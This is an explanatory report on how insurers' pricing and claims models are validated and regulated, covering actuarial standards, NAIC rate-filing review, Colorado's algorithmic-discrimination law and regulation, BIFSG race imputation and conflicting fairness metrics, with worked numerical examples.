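Actuaries in the United States also have professional duties that apply whatever their employer's procedure. The main ones for models are in the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, in force since October 2020. An actuary who builds, selects or uses a model on which others will materially rely should understand its intended purpose and judge whether its structure suits that purpose. She should test it, for example by checking formulas and varying the assumptions, and validate the output, for example against past results. She "may consider" a review by another professional but does not have to get one, so a model can meet the standard without the independent validation that bank guidance treats as central.

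No. 56 also covers models built by others. An actuary who uses a vendor's roof score but cannot see how the software works should disclose how far she relies on it. She should also make a reasonable attempt to learn what the vendor designed it for, how it works in general, which inputs affect it most, and what its main strengths and limits are. She doesn't have to obtain the code or the training photographs. If she learns that the vendor built the score to choose houses for inspection, she has reason to doubt that it is suitable for pricing.

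The Actuarial Standards Board's *Data Quality* (2016), standard No. 23, sets the rules for data. The actuary should normally review the data by examining its obvious characteristics, but she need not audit it or determine whether somebody falsified it. She should notice a policyholder born in 1880, but she will probably miss a credit record that belongs to another person with the same name. The supplier remains responsible for accuracy, and the actuary discloses her reliance on the supplier's data and any serious doubts about it. *Professionalism Counts* (2017), from the American Academy of Actuaries, the profession's national body, adds that this reliance is "not intended to be passive."

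The Actuarial Standards Board's Standard No. 12, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, governs how actuaries sort people into price classes. The 2005 version is still in force. The actuary should choose characteristics that are related to expected outcomes. A correlation is enough, so she does not have to show, for example, that a poor credit record causes fires. When she later reviews the classification system, she should examine actual experience.

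Brian Mullen, who chaired the task force revising ASOP No. 12, noted in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Proposed Revisions to ASOP No. 12* (2024) that the word "model" does not appear in the current text. The Actuarial Standards Board's draft revision, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, would require a rational explanation showing that a characteristic's link to risk is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary," and would have actuaries consider unintended bias. Comments closed in May 2024. The task force was still working in 2025, according to the board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and the board's news page listed no adoption as of September 2026.

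All three standards apply only to actuaries performing actuarial services. A data scientist or nurse who designs a claims tool has no duties under them, even if the tool affects more people than a pricing model does.

### Measuring a pricing model

To find a pricing model's holdout error, developers set aside part of the data, say 30,000 of 100,000 past policies, and fit the model to the rest. They then use the model to predict losses on the 30,000 and measure how far off the predictions are. A model that does much better on the policies it was built from has fitted quirks of that data, which is called overfitting. Errors on single policies are always large, since most houses don't burn in a given year, so actuaries also look at errors across groups of policies.

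For lift, they sort the withheld policies by predicted loss and divide them into ten equal groups. If actual losses average $2,400 in the top group and $400 in the bottom one, the lift is 6. The Gini coefficient measures the same sorting across all policies. Actuaries line up the policies from the lowest predicted loss to the highest and plot the share of actual losses that has accumulated at each point:

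Gini = 1 − 2 × (area under the curve)

If the predictions are no better than chance, the half of policies with the lower predictions accounts for half the losses, so the area under the Lorenz curve is 0.5 and the Gini is 0. If that half accounts for only 20% of losses, and losses are spread evenly within each half, the area is 0.35 and the Gini is 0.3.

Lift and Gini test only how well a model ranks risks. If an insurer doubled every prediction, and every premium with it, neither measure would change. Calibration tests whether the predicted amounts match actual losses. Among houses with a predicted loss of about $1,000 a year, for example, actual losses should average about $1,000.

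The population stability index (PSI) measures drift, meaning a change over time in the people or scores that a model deals with. The insurer divides scores into bands and compares each band's share today with its share when the developers built the model:

PSI = sum over bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then)

Suppose 50% of applicants once had low scores, 30% middling and 20% high, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The population stability index (PSI) is about 0.06. Under a rule of thumb from credit scoring, values under 0.1 are minor and values over 0.25 are a reason to investigate. The index can show that the applicants have changed but not whether the scores are right, so a claims screen that wrongly flags the same kinds of patients every month can have a PSI close to zero.

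### How states review rate filings

Auto and home insurers that use a model for pricing often have to explain it to a state regulator in a rate filing. In December 2020, an NAIC committee adopted a white paper on how to review such models, JD Supra reported. The paper dealt mainly with GLMs, which were still the industry standard a year later, according to *Random Forest Models* (Kloese, 2021). By then, NAIC staff had already reviewed trees and neural networks without specific guidance. Guidance on trees followed in summer 2022, and guidance on additive models, which extend GLMs with smooth curves, followed in spring 2023, according to an NAIC presentation (2024).

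With a GLM, the reviewer checks how certain each factor is and compares the factor with the rating manual. The reviewer also checks correlations, because two variables that carry nearly the same information, such as the age of a house and the age of its wiring, can distort each other's factors. Trees handle this overlap better because each split uses only one variable, but the NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) calls them "notorious for overfitting."

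The reviewer of a tree model asks for lift charts on both the training data and the withheld data. A steep drop in lift on the withheld data suggests overfitting. The reviewer also asks how many trees there are, how many questions deep they go (eight is already extremely high) and what fraction of each correction the program adds, commonly 0.20 or less. Because a tree model has no single factor for a variable, the insurer supplies a chart of how predictions change with that variable and explains why the pattern makes sense. Some of these charts assume that the variables are independent, so they can include combinations that rarely exist, such as a new house with a 30-year-old roof. The reviewer can use five to ten sample records to check that the documented steps reproduce the model's output.

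The NAIC ranks the information that reviewers may request in four levels, and reviewers request fourth-level information only when they have serious concerns. They will normally see how much renewal premiums would change, but the list of variables that cause the largest changes is at the fourth level.

Insurers have objected to the demand for explanations. NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, argued in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that the draft white paper would impose tests of causation and intuitiveness "with no basis in controlling law." Under the 2022 appendix, insurers are not expected to prove causation, but a variable without a rational explanation may face closer scrutiny. Even this scrutiny goes beyond the 2005 actuarial standard, under which a correlation is enough.

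State departments that lack modeling experts can ask the NAIC's staff for a technical report. In a draft manual, the NAIC (2025) generally limits these reports to models from the 20 largest insurance groups and from vendors active in at least ten states, and each state can submit two new models a month. Review of a small insurer's tree-based model may therefore depend on its own state's expertise. The staff do not recommend approval or rejection, and they do not test for racial disparities. The guidance on tree-based models covers only those used to set auto and home rates, so models that screen claims do not go through this review.

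### When half the flags are wrong

A claims screen sorts claims into two groups, so it needs other measures. Its sensitivity is the share of non-payable claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of payable claims it clears. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 5% are not payable, and its screen has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Not payable | Payable | Total |
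|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45,000 | 47,500 | 92,500 |
| Cleared | 5,000 | 902,500 | 907,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

The screen classifies 94.75% of claims correctly, but 51% of the claims it flags are payable. Payable claims outnumber non-payable ones 19 to 1, so the screen's small error rate on payable claims produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

A more sensitive screen would hardly reduce the share of flags that are wrong. Even if it caught all 50,000 non-payable claims, that share would still be 49%. To cut it to 10% at the original sensitivity, the insurer would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

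The overall specificity can also hide errors concentrated in one type of care. Suppose 50,000 of the payable claims are for rehabilitation, and the screen wrongly flags half of them but only 2.5% of the other payable claims. That makes 25,000 plus 22,500 wrong flags, or 47,500 in total, and the overall specificity is still 95%. A validator will notice the problem only by breaking the results down by type of care. The 47,500 claimants face a delay if staff examine every flagged file properly, but they are wrongly denied if staff reject the flagged claims in batches.

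### Claims that leave no later outcome

The calculation assumes that somebody knows which claims were payable. An insurer can check its pricing by waiting. If it predicted average losses of $1,000 on 20,000 houses, it will learn the actual losses within a few years. It can check a roof model even sooner by sending inspectors to a random sample of roofs. But if an insurer refuses to cover a knee operation and the patient never has it, nobody finds out how it would have gone. Even if she pays for it herself and recovers well, her recovery doesn't show whether the plan's terms covered it.

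A denial can make a bad forecast look accurate. Suppose a tool forecasts a 17-day stay in a nursing facility, the insurer stops paying on day 17, and the patient goes home because she can't afford to stay. The record shows a 17-day stay, so a validator who compares it with the forecast finds no error. Testing on holdout data won't reveal the problem if the insurer cut those stays short too.

Many claims models are trained on the decisions of the insurer's own staff, and validators use the same decisions as the correct answers, as CVS did in its 2019 test. If staff are too strict about rehabilitation, a model that copies them will pass validation.

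The bank regulators drew their guidance from supervisory experience and industry feedback, and the Actuarial Standards Board revised its modeling standard through four drafts in response to comments. Neither document measures how many errors validation prevents, and the Federal Reserve warns that material model risk can remain even after rigorous validation. The CVS test is some evidence that trials can expose a setting that costs the insurer money, but not that they can expose one that leads to wrongful denials. Most health insurers in the NAIC's survey documented their models' accuracy, but that does not show that the models improved as a result.

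An insurer can produce some of the missing evidence itself by having clinicians re-review a random sample of approvals and denials without knowing the model's output or the original decision. Validators could then compare the model's output with judgments it did not influence, and estimate its sensitivity and specificity for each type of care.

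## Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms

Bank guidance and actuarial standards do not require insurers to compare prices or denials between racial groups, and NAIC staff do not make that comparison when they review rate filings. Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169 was meant to make insurers do it. The House passed the bill 41–23, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on July 6, 2021. All 25 sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021).

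### What counts as unfair discrimination

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) added section 10-3-1104.9 to the state's statutes. It forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly based on race, color, religion, disability, sex, gender identity, gender expression, sexual orientation, or national or ethnic origin. Age and income are not listed. Legislators had at one point removed disability from the bill, and the Colorado Cross Disability Coalition (2021) asked a House committee that May to restore it. The ban applies to marketing, underwriting, pricing, utilization management, reimbursement methods and claims management.

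Under a second ban, an insurer may use external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS), but not in a way that discriminates unfairly. ECDIS are data that an insurer uses to supplement its traditional practices or to establish "lifestyle indicators." The statute's examples include credit scores, social media habits, purchasing habits, home ownership, education and court records. Morelli (2021) noted in *Colorado Law Bars Insurance Discrimination By Data* that the act does not directly bar credit histories.

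Under the statute's definition, unfair discrimination includes any case with these four elements:

1. The insurer uses ECDIS, or an algorithm or predictive model that draws on them.
2. The data or the model has a correlation to a protected trait.
3. The use results in a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait.
4. The negative outcome "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice," which includes losses and underwriting costs.

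The law does not require intent, so an insurer that never thought about race can still break it. The definition also does not mention less discriminatory alternatives, which can decide a federal housing case. The statute gives no figures for how strong a correlation must be or how large a gap is disproportionate, and it does not define what makes a correlation with losses reasonable.

### A surcharge for poor credit

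A hypothetical auto insurer covers 10,000 Black and 10,000 white drivers. It charges drivers with low credit-based insurance scores an extra $300 a year, and 4,000 of the Black drivers and 2,000 of the white drivers pay it.

The score comes from a credit report, so it is ECDIS. It correlates with race, since 40% of Black drivers have a low score, compared with 20% of white drivers. Black drivers pay $120 in surcharges on average and white drivers pay $60, so the negative outcome falls more heavily on Black drivers. Whether the surcharge is unlawful then depends on the fourth element, and therefore on how much low-score drivers cost the insurer.

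If the surcharged drivers cost the insurer $300 a year more than other drivers, whatever their race, their losses explain the whole surcharge and there is no excess. If they cost only $200 more, losses explain $40 of the $60 gap between the groups, and the other $20 is excess. But the ordinary actuarial rule already forbids a $300 surcharge for a $200 difference in cost, so Colorado's definition adds little here.

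It could matter more when costs differ within the low-score group. Suppose low-score Black drivers cost $250 more than drivers with better scores, and low-score white drivers cost $400 more. The average across all 6,000 is still $300, so the surcharge passes the actuarial test, but each Black driver who pays it is charged $50 too much and each white driver $100 too little. The surcharge is lawful if the fourth element requires one comparison across all drivers, but probably not if it requires a separate comparison for each group. The insurer could not fix this by setting a different surcharge for each race, because that would be disparate treatment. It would have to look for another variable, perhaps mileage, that accounts for the difference.

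The statute leaves the insurance commissioner to decide which comparison is right. The commissioner must adopt rules on how an insurer can show that it has tested for unfair discrimination, but the statute sets no deadline for them.

### Tools that the law mostly misses

The act exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies. It also protects older practices, including long-established ways of settling claims. A life insurer may keep using an applicant's medical history where it bears directly on the risk of death, and does not have to test it separately. But if the insurer puts blood pressure and a credit score into the same model, a test of that model includes both.

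These limits matter most for claims decisions. The act defines an algorithm as a computational process that "informs human decision making," which is broad enough to include Cigna's PxDx, regardless of how the company describes it. But the outcome test applies only to algorithms that use ECDIS, and the codes on a doctor's bill are probably not ECDIS. The test probably wouldn't cover a tool like nH Predict either, because it relies on diagnoses and physical function, and the state's regulation for health plans excludes a person's medical records from ECDIS. The general ban on unfair discrimination still applies to both kinds of tool, but without the outcome test to define what it requires.

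### Regulation 10-1-1

On September 21, 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance, the state's regulator, adopted Regulation 10-1-1, which at first covered only life insurers (Locke Lord, *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination*, 2023). Two years later it extended the rule to private passenger auto insurers and health benefit plans. The regulation does not cover home insurers, although the statute does.

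The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* requires insurers that use ECDIS to set up a governance and risk management framework. Many of the duties in Section 5, including inventory, version control and monitoring, resemble the model-risk cycle that insurers took from banks. The board or one of its committees oversees the framework, and senior managers answer for the strategy. A group from departments such as legal, actuarial, data science and customer service governs the models. The insurer must explain material changes to its inventory, rank its models' risks with their effects on consumers in mind, and review the framework every year. The insurer remains responsible even if a vendor supplies the score.

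Some duties go beyond bank practice. An insurer must have a process for complaints about its use of external consumer data and information sources (ECDIS) and must give people the information they need "to take meaningful action" after an adverse decision. In health insurance, a medical provider must be ultimately responsible when an insurer uses such data in deciding to deny prior authorization.

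The framework is narrower than the statute because insurers only have to design it to find unfair discrimination "with respect to race." An auto insurer can therefore comply with Section 5 without checking whether its telematics score disadvantages drivers with disabilities.

| | Life | Auto and health |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation takes effect | Nov. 14, 2023 | Oct. 15, 2025 |
| Progress report due | June 1, 2024 | Dec. 1, 2025 |
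| First compliance report due | Dec. 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |
| Later reports due | Every Dec. 1 | Every July 1 |

A compliance report can be at most ten pages long. It lists the job title and qualifications of the person responsible for each duty, and an officer signs it to attest that the insurer complies. An insurer that can't attest files a corrective action plan instead. An insurer that uses no ECDIS submits a yearly statement to that effect. Penalties for noncompliance range from fines to the loss of a license.

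The Division's December 2024 draft would have required a documented evaluation of ECDIS for bias and disparities, and a clear explanation to consumers of how the data or model contributed to an adverse decision. The final version dropped both requirements, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025).

### The missing test

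Section 5 also requires each insurer to describe the quantitative testing it has done "pursuant to requirements established by the Division," but the Division has not established any such requirements.

The Colorado Division of Insurance published a draft testing rule for life insurers in late September 2023. The draft would have required insurers to test every year for unfair discrimination by race or ethnicity, using estimates of each applicant's race (Mayer Brown, 2023). In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade association, presented its own version. More than a year later the standards were still "under consideration," according to *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025).

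Life insurers asked the Colorado Division of Insurance how they could describe tests that did not exist. The Division responded in October 2024 with Bulletin B-10.004, which waived the requirement to describe testing in that year's report. In October 2025, the Division's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended the waiver to that December's report but said that later reports would have to describe testing.

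The Division reversed that position on June 10, 2026, three weeks before the first auto and health compliance reports were due. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the new version waives the description for all three lines until the Division adopts a testing rule. The Division does not appear to have adopted one by early December 2026.

The waiver concerns only a passage in a report, but the missing testing rule matters more. Section 5 requires the framework to provide for insurers to remedy unfair discrimination "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division." Without those requirements, nothing can trigger that duty. The auto insurer with the $300 surcharge could keep a perfect inventory, hold every board meeting and truthfully attest to compliance without ever calculating what Black drivers pay. The statute's general ban still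 applies to insurers, some may run their own tests, and the commissioner can investigate any insurer's models. But an investigator would first have to define the four elements numerically, as the testing rule was supposed to do.

### The insurer clause in Senate Bill 26-189

Colorado also passed a broader AI law in 2024. It would have required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care (Byte Back, 2026), but the legislature repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, became law on May 14, 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

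When an automated system has materially influenced an important decision about someone, the new act gives that person rights including a notice, a chance to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, human review. These decisions include insurance underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims adjudication. But the Colorado General Assembly's enrolled *Senate Bill 26-189* automatically treats insurers and affiliates "subject to the requirements" of section 10-3-1104.9 as complying with the whole new scheme in their insurance business.

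The clause applies to any insurer subject to section 10-3-1104.9, whether or not the insurer obeys that section. Read literally, it means that an auto insurer that files no reports under Regulation 10-1-1 has broken insurance law but still complies with the AI act. A home insurer is probably treated the same way, since the 2021 statute covers it even though the regulation does not. The text could also be read to mean that an insurer is not "subject to the requirements" until the commissioner has adopted rules for its line of business.

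An insurer not covered by the clause, such as a title insurer, must give consumers the act's notice after an adverse outcome, to the extent that the notice rules apply. All insurers must follow the act when they use AI to hire their own staff. Health insurers have a second exemption, which frees organizations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA from most of the act's provisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies.

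In Colorado, a tenant rejected by a landlord because of an automated score will have a right to an explanation under the AI act, but a driver rejected by an insurer because of a similar score will have to rely on insurance law. The legislature gave the insurance commissioner power to write new rules on notices to consumers, effective immediately, but did not require the commissioner to write any.

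The attorney general enforces the act, and individuals cannot sue under it. His office published draft rules in August, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), and held a hearing on October 26. The draft leaves the act's exemptions in place. Enforcement is in some doubt. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold because the AI company xAI had sued over the 2024 act, but in late November *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the starting date.

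### Arguments over the 2021 law

Consumer groups supported the law because they thought insurers could discriminate unintentionally. In the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative's *Support for SB21-169* (2021), a June letter urging the governor to sign the bill, advocates warned that insurers' use of big data and algorithms could "perhaps inadvertently" perpetuate systemic racism. Testing outcomes addresses that concern directly, while a governance rule does so only if someone at the insurer chooses to examine them.

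Lawyers who advise insurers have objected to the workload and to the proposed testing method. Faegre Drinker's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management Obligations* predicted "a significant compliance lift" on a short timeline. The complaint is fair for a small auto insurer that buys one vendor's score, but less so for a large one that already keeps a model inventory. Debevoise argued that estimating every applicant's race would introduce a significant error rate. The statute does not require insurers to ask applicants for their race, so any test has to rely on estimates or on data from another source. Errors in the estimates affect how much weight a test result deserves, but an insurer that accepts no estimates may have no way to test at all.

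Actuaries' current standard lets them use a characteristic that correlates with losses, but Colorado may require them to show that the correlation justifies the outcome for each group. An insurer that gives up an accurate score also risks losing low-risk customers to a rival that keeps it. The fourth element partly addresses this concern by letting losses justify a gap. Actuarial Review, the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, expects actuaries to develop bias-testing protocols with legal and data science colleagues, and advises insurers that operate in several states to build frameworks that can adapt to different rules.

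### Results after five years

The law has led to detailed governance duties, and the Division can now demand an inventory of the consumer data and models that life, auto and health insurers use. This saves examiners from having to find the models one by one.

It is much harder to tell whether any consumer pays a fairer price as a result, because the act makes the documents that insurers give the Division confidential. Journalists can't get them through an open-records request, and a driver who sues her insurer can't obtain them from the Division or use them as evidence. The Division had to report to legislators each year on any rate changes that resulted from the law, but that requirement expired in July 2025. The commissioner may still publish aggregated figures, such as the average gap in credit surcharges across all auto insurers, but that average would be meaningful only if the insurers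 all measured the gap in the same way.

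## Testing models for racial disparities

Insurers need to know their customers' race to measure racial disparities, but they seldom have this information. *Statistical Methods for Imputing Race and Ethnicity* (Baeder, Baird and colleagues, 2024) reports that home and auto insurers have not collected it systematically and that health insurers' records are often incomplete. Most tests therefore start by estimating race.

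### Estimating race from names and addresses

BIFSG adds the first name to an older method called BISG, which uses only the surname and the place of residence. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set out the formula, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

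The software computes this product for every racial group and divides each one by the sum of all the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The figures for surnames and places come from the Census, and those for first names usually come from a list of mortgage applicants.

Andrews (2024), in *A Summary of Research Sponsored by the Society of Actuaries*, uses name and address to estimate the probability that a Jose Garcia in ZIP code 63144 is Hispanic. About 92% of Americans named Garcia are Hispanic and 5% are white, so the surname alone gives odds of 17 to 1 that he is Hispanic rather than white. In mortgage data, the name Jose is 77 times as common among Hispanic people as among white people, which raises the odds to about 1,300 to 1. His address lowers them to roughly 170 to 1, because 39 of every million white Americans live in that ZIP code but only 5 of every million Hispanic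 Americans do. With all racial and ethnic groups included, Andrews gets a 99.1% probability that he is Hispanic.

Other names are less informative. R-bloggers' *Testing racial predictions with BISG* (2026) gives the example of Mary Johnson, who lives in Essex County, New Jersey. Her surname gives a 34% probability that she is Black, her county raises it to 74%, and her first name lowers it to 72%. An insurer that assigns each customer the most probable label will count her as Black, and will be wrong about more than a quarter of customers like her. It could instead keep the probabilities and count her among Black customers with a weight of 0.72.

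The formula assumes that surname, first name and place are unrelated among people of the same race, but relatives who share a surname often live near each other. Marriage also causes errors, which *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) examines in voter data. A woman who takes the surname of a husband of another race often gets the wrong label. If women in such marriages also differ from other women in the outcome under study, the errors will not average out.

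Xin and colleagues measured BIFSG's errors on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The first column of the table shows how often each label was right. The second, calculated from their counts, shows what share of each group the method identified correctly.

| Group | Labels that were right | Share of the group found |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86.1% | 91.0% |
| Hispanic | 74.0% | 79.5% |
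| Black | 73.9% | 64.7% |
| Asian | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| Other | 20.0% | 13.4% |

The method labeled 81% of all voters correctly, but two-thirds of the voters were white. It failed to identify more than a third of Black voters as Black, and it labeled nine out of ten of those as white. Overall accuracy hides this kind of error elsewhere too. *STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error rate of only 15.1% for BISG on Florida voters.

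Adding first names to BISG, as BIFSG does, can make the estimates worse. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) found that BIFSG's coverage of Black borrowers in a federal loan program was 43.4% worse than BISG's, mainly because of gaps in the first-name list.

### Colorado's draft test

In 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance drafted a yearly test for life insurers, which the state has never adopted. The draft, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would have required insurers to first use Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) to estimate whether each applicant was Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white. Insurers would then have compared each of the other three groups with white applicants.

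Suppose a life insurer uses a credit-based mortality score to assess 12,000 applicants, of whom 9,500 are white and 2,500 are Black. It approves 90% of the white applicants and 84% of the Black applicants. For now, assume the insurer knows each applicant's race.

The insurer first fits a logistic regression, a formula that relates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to other variables. Here the outcome is approval and the main variable is race. The insurer may also control for policy type, face amount (the sum payable at death), age, gender and tobacco use, so that it compares applicants who are alike in these respects. In this example the groups do not differ on any of them, so the gap stays at six points.

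The insurer then checks the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if race had no connection with approval. If the p-value is 0.05 or more, the approval test ends. With 12,000 applicants, the p-value is far below 0.05, so the insurer looks at the size of the gap. A gap of five percentage points or more leads to further testing, and this one is six.

A separate test covers the premium per $1,000 of face amount. The insurer uses a linear regression, which estimates differences in dollars, with the same controls and significance level. It then checks whether a group's rate is at least 5% above the average for all policies. If white customers pay $2.00 and Black customers pay $2.16, the overall average is about $2.03, so Black customers pay 6% more than the average and 8% more than white customers. The draft's comparison is more lenient because Black customers' own premiums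 raise the average.

An insurer that exceeds either threshold has to find the variables responsible. It fits two more regressions with all its underwriting variables, adding race only to the second. It then compares the coefficients, or weights, of each external variable in the two regressions. Suppose a low credit score adds $0.40 per $1,000 to the premium in the first regression and $0.39 in the second. Under the draft, any difference makes the variable and the model that uses it unfairly discriminatory, so the insurer would have to make corrections because of a difference of one cent per $1,000.

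### How wrong labels change the gap

In practice this insurer would have only BIFSG labels. Suppose that it labels 2,000 applicants Black and 10,000 white, and that 75% of the first group and 10% of the second are actually Black. These shares are close to the 73.9% and 10.7% in North Carolina. The approval rates become:

labeled Black: 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 90% = 85.5%

labeled white: 0.10 × 84% + 0.90 × 90% = 89.4%

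Wrong labels multiply the true six-point gap by 0.75 − 0.10, or 0.65, so it now appears as 3.9 points. That is below the threshold, so the approval test ends. The premium gap also goes undetected, because customers labeled Black pay about $2.12, only 4% above the average. As a result, the insurer never examines its credit score. With labels this accurate, the true approval gap would have to reach 7.7 points before the draft required a closer look.

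This calculation assumes that, within each race, the insurer approves mislabeled and correctly labeled applicants at the same rate. But suppose that the 1,000 Black applicants labeled white live in wealthier, mostly white areas, and that the insurer approves 90% of them. If it still approves 84% of Black applicants overall, it must approve only 80% of the other 1,500. The approval rate is then 82.5% for applicants labeled Black and 90% for those labeled white, so the measured gap is 7.5 points, although the true gap is still six.

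Xin and colleagues found both effects in car insurance prices. They assigned each North Carolina driver the average advertised premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code. Using drivers' self-reported race, they found that Black drivers' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white drivers'. If wrong labels had only mixed the groups, this gap would have shrunk to $1.71. But the gap measured with BIFSG labels was $3.42, because both the labeling errors and the prices were related to where people lived. After controls for age, gender and local economic conditions, the gap was $2.27 with BIFSG labels and $1.74 with self-reported race.

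A regulator therefore can't correct the result just by dividing it by 0.65. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold data on race and run the comparison without showing the insurer individual records. Researchers can also ask people their race directly, as in the survey that plaintiffs used against State Farm.

### Why almost every variable would fail

The draft's last stage has a problem that perfect data on race would not solve. In a linear regression with two racial groups, adding race changes the coefficient of a variable as follows:

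coefficient without race = coefficient with race + c × d

*c* is the racial difference in premiums that remains after the regression accounts for everything else, and *d* is the variable's remaining link with race. In the example, *c* could be $0.05 and *d* could be 0.20, which would mean that the share of Black customers is 20 percentage points higher among people with low scores than among otherwise similar people without low scores. The product of *c* and *d* is the one-cent change. It is zero only if *c* or *d* is exactly zero, which hardly ever happens in real data. A variable that correlates with race would therefore nearly always fail, even if it predicted deaths equally well in every group. In a logistic regression, a coefficient can change even if the variable has no link with race.

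The test can also miss a blatant proxy. Insurers calculate premiums from a fixed rating plan. If the regression reproduces that plan exactly, adding race can't improve the fit, so *c* is zero and no coefficient changes, even if the insurer picked one of the variables as a stand-in for race. To detect a proxy, the insurer would have to run the comparison on deaths or losses to see whether the variable predicts risk within each racial group.

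The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) told the Division that adding a variable to a regression often changes the other coefficients. It offered to help set a threshold for how large a change should count, but did not propose one. A threshold would be an obvious remedy, though the test could still miss proxies.

The Academy also objected to the use of p-values, since in a very large sample even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. The draft addresses this by also requiring a gap of five points or 5%. It doesn't address the opposite problem, that a small insurer may have too few applicants for a real gap to be significant. With 1,200 applicants instead of 12,000, the 3.9-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.11, and the test would end at the first check. Combining several insurers' data would help, but the draft has each insurer test alone.

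Another objection was that the draft left health history out of the controls for the first two tests. A group in worse health will have a lower approval rate at any life insurer that considers health. The draft adds health history at the last stage, along with the other traditional factors, but at that stage a one-cent change is enough to fail a variable.

Adding controls can also hide a disparity. According to Xin and colleagues, the life insurers' June 2024 alternative would have controlled for the model's own output. If an insurer approves everyone above a set score, two applicants with the same score always get the same decision. The comparison would then show no racial gap, even if the model gave Black applicants low scores for no good reason. The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) welcomed the alternative's flexibility but questioned whether a regression was necessary as a starting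 point and whether Colorado has enough life insurance applications to give significant results.

### Definitions of fairness that conflict

Even with perfect data, an insurer must decide which gap to measure. The auto insurer in the earlier example charges drivers with low credit scores an extra $300. This surcharge applies to 4,000 of its 10,000 Black drivers and 2,000 of its 10,000 white drivers. Suppose that 20% of drivers with low scores and 10% of other drivers file a claim, regardless of race.

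Demographic parity requires the same share of each racial group to pay the surcharge. Equal error rates require that, among drivers who turn out to have no claim, the same share of each group pays the surcharge, and that among drivers who do have a claim, the same share of each group avoids it. Calibration within groups requires drivers with the same score to have the same risk of a claim, whatever their race.

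| Criterion | Formula | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(surcharge) | 40% | 20% |
| Equal error rates | P(surcharge given no claim) | 37% | 18% |
| | P(no surcharge given a claim) | 43% | 67% |
| Calibration within groups | P(claim given low score) | 20% | 20% |
| | P(claim given better score) | 10% | 10% |

The surcharge satisfies calibration and fails the other two criteria. To reach demographic parity, with 30% of each group paying the surcharge, the insurer could exempt 1,000 Black drivers with low scores and surcharge 1,000 white drivers with better scores. But then 20% of the Black drivers who pay the surcharge would file a claim, compared with 17% of the white drivers who pay it. The surcharge would no longer indicate the same risk in both groups, and the insurer would be setting prices by race.

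The conflict with equal error rates follows from an identity that holds within each group:

P(surcharge | no claim) = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

In this formula, *p* is the share of drivers who file a claim, *v* is the share of surcharged drivers who file one, and *m* is the share of claimants who are not surcharged. *p* is 14% for Black drivers and 12% for white drivers. If *v* and *m* were the same for both groups, the left side would have to differ. All three could match only if the groups had equal claim rates or the predictions were perfect.

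Error rates also suit some insurance decisions better than others. A driver who is charged a high-risk price and then has no accident was not necessarily misclassified, because insurers price the chance of a loss. But a claims screen that flags a valid claim has made a mistake, and comparing the rates of such mistakes by race is meaningful.

Discrimination-free pricing tries to remove only the part of a price that comes from a variable's role as a proxy. For a driver with features x, such as a low credit score, the price before expenses is:

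price(x) = sum over races of (expected loss given x and race × that race's share of all drivers)

An ordinary model without a race field in effect weights expected losses by each race's share of drivers *with the same features*. Suppose a low score adds $200 to expected losses for both Black and white drivers, and Black drivers cost $200 more than white drivers with the same score, perhaps because the roads in their neighborhoods are worse.

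| | Expected loss, Black drivers | Expected loss, white drivers | Ordinary price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low score | $1,200 | $1,000 | $1,133 | $1,100 |
| Better score | $1,000 | $800 | $886 | $900 |

The ordinary model adds $248 to the premium for a low score. Of that, $48 is there because drivers with low scores are more often Black. The remaining $200 is the discrimination-free surcharge, which equals the extra losses associated with a low score within each group. This method makes the comparison of coefficients attempted in Colorado's draft, but with losses in place of premiums. It could also measure in dollars the statute's fourth element, the part of a negative outcome that exceeds the reasonable correlation with losses.

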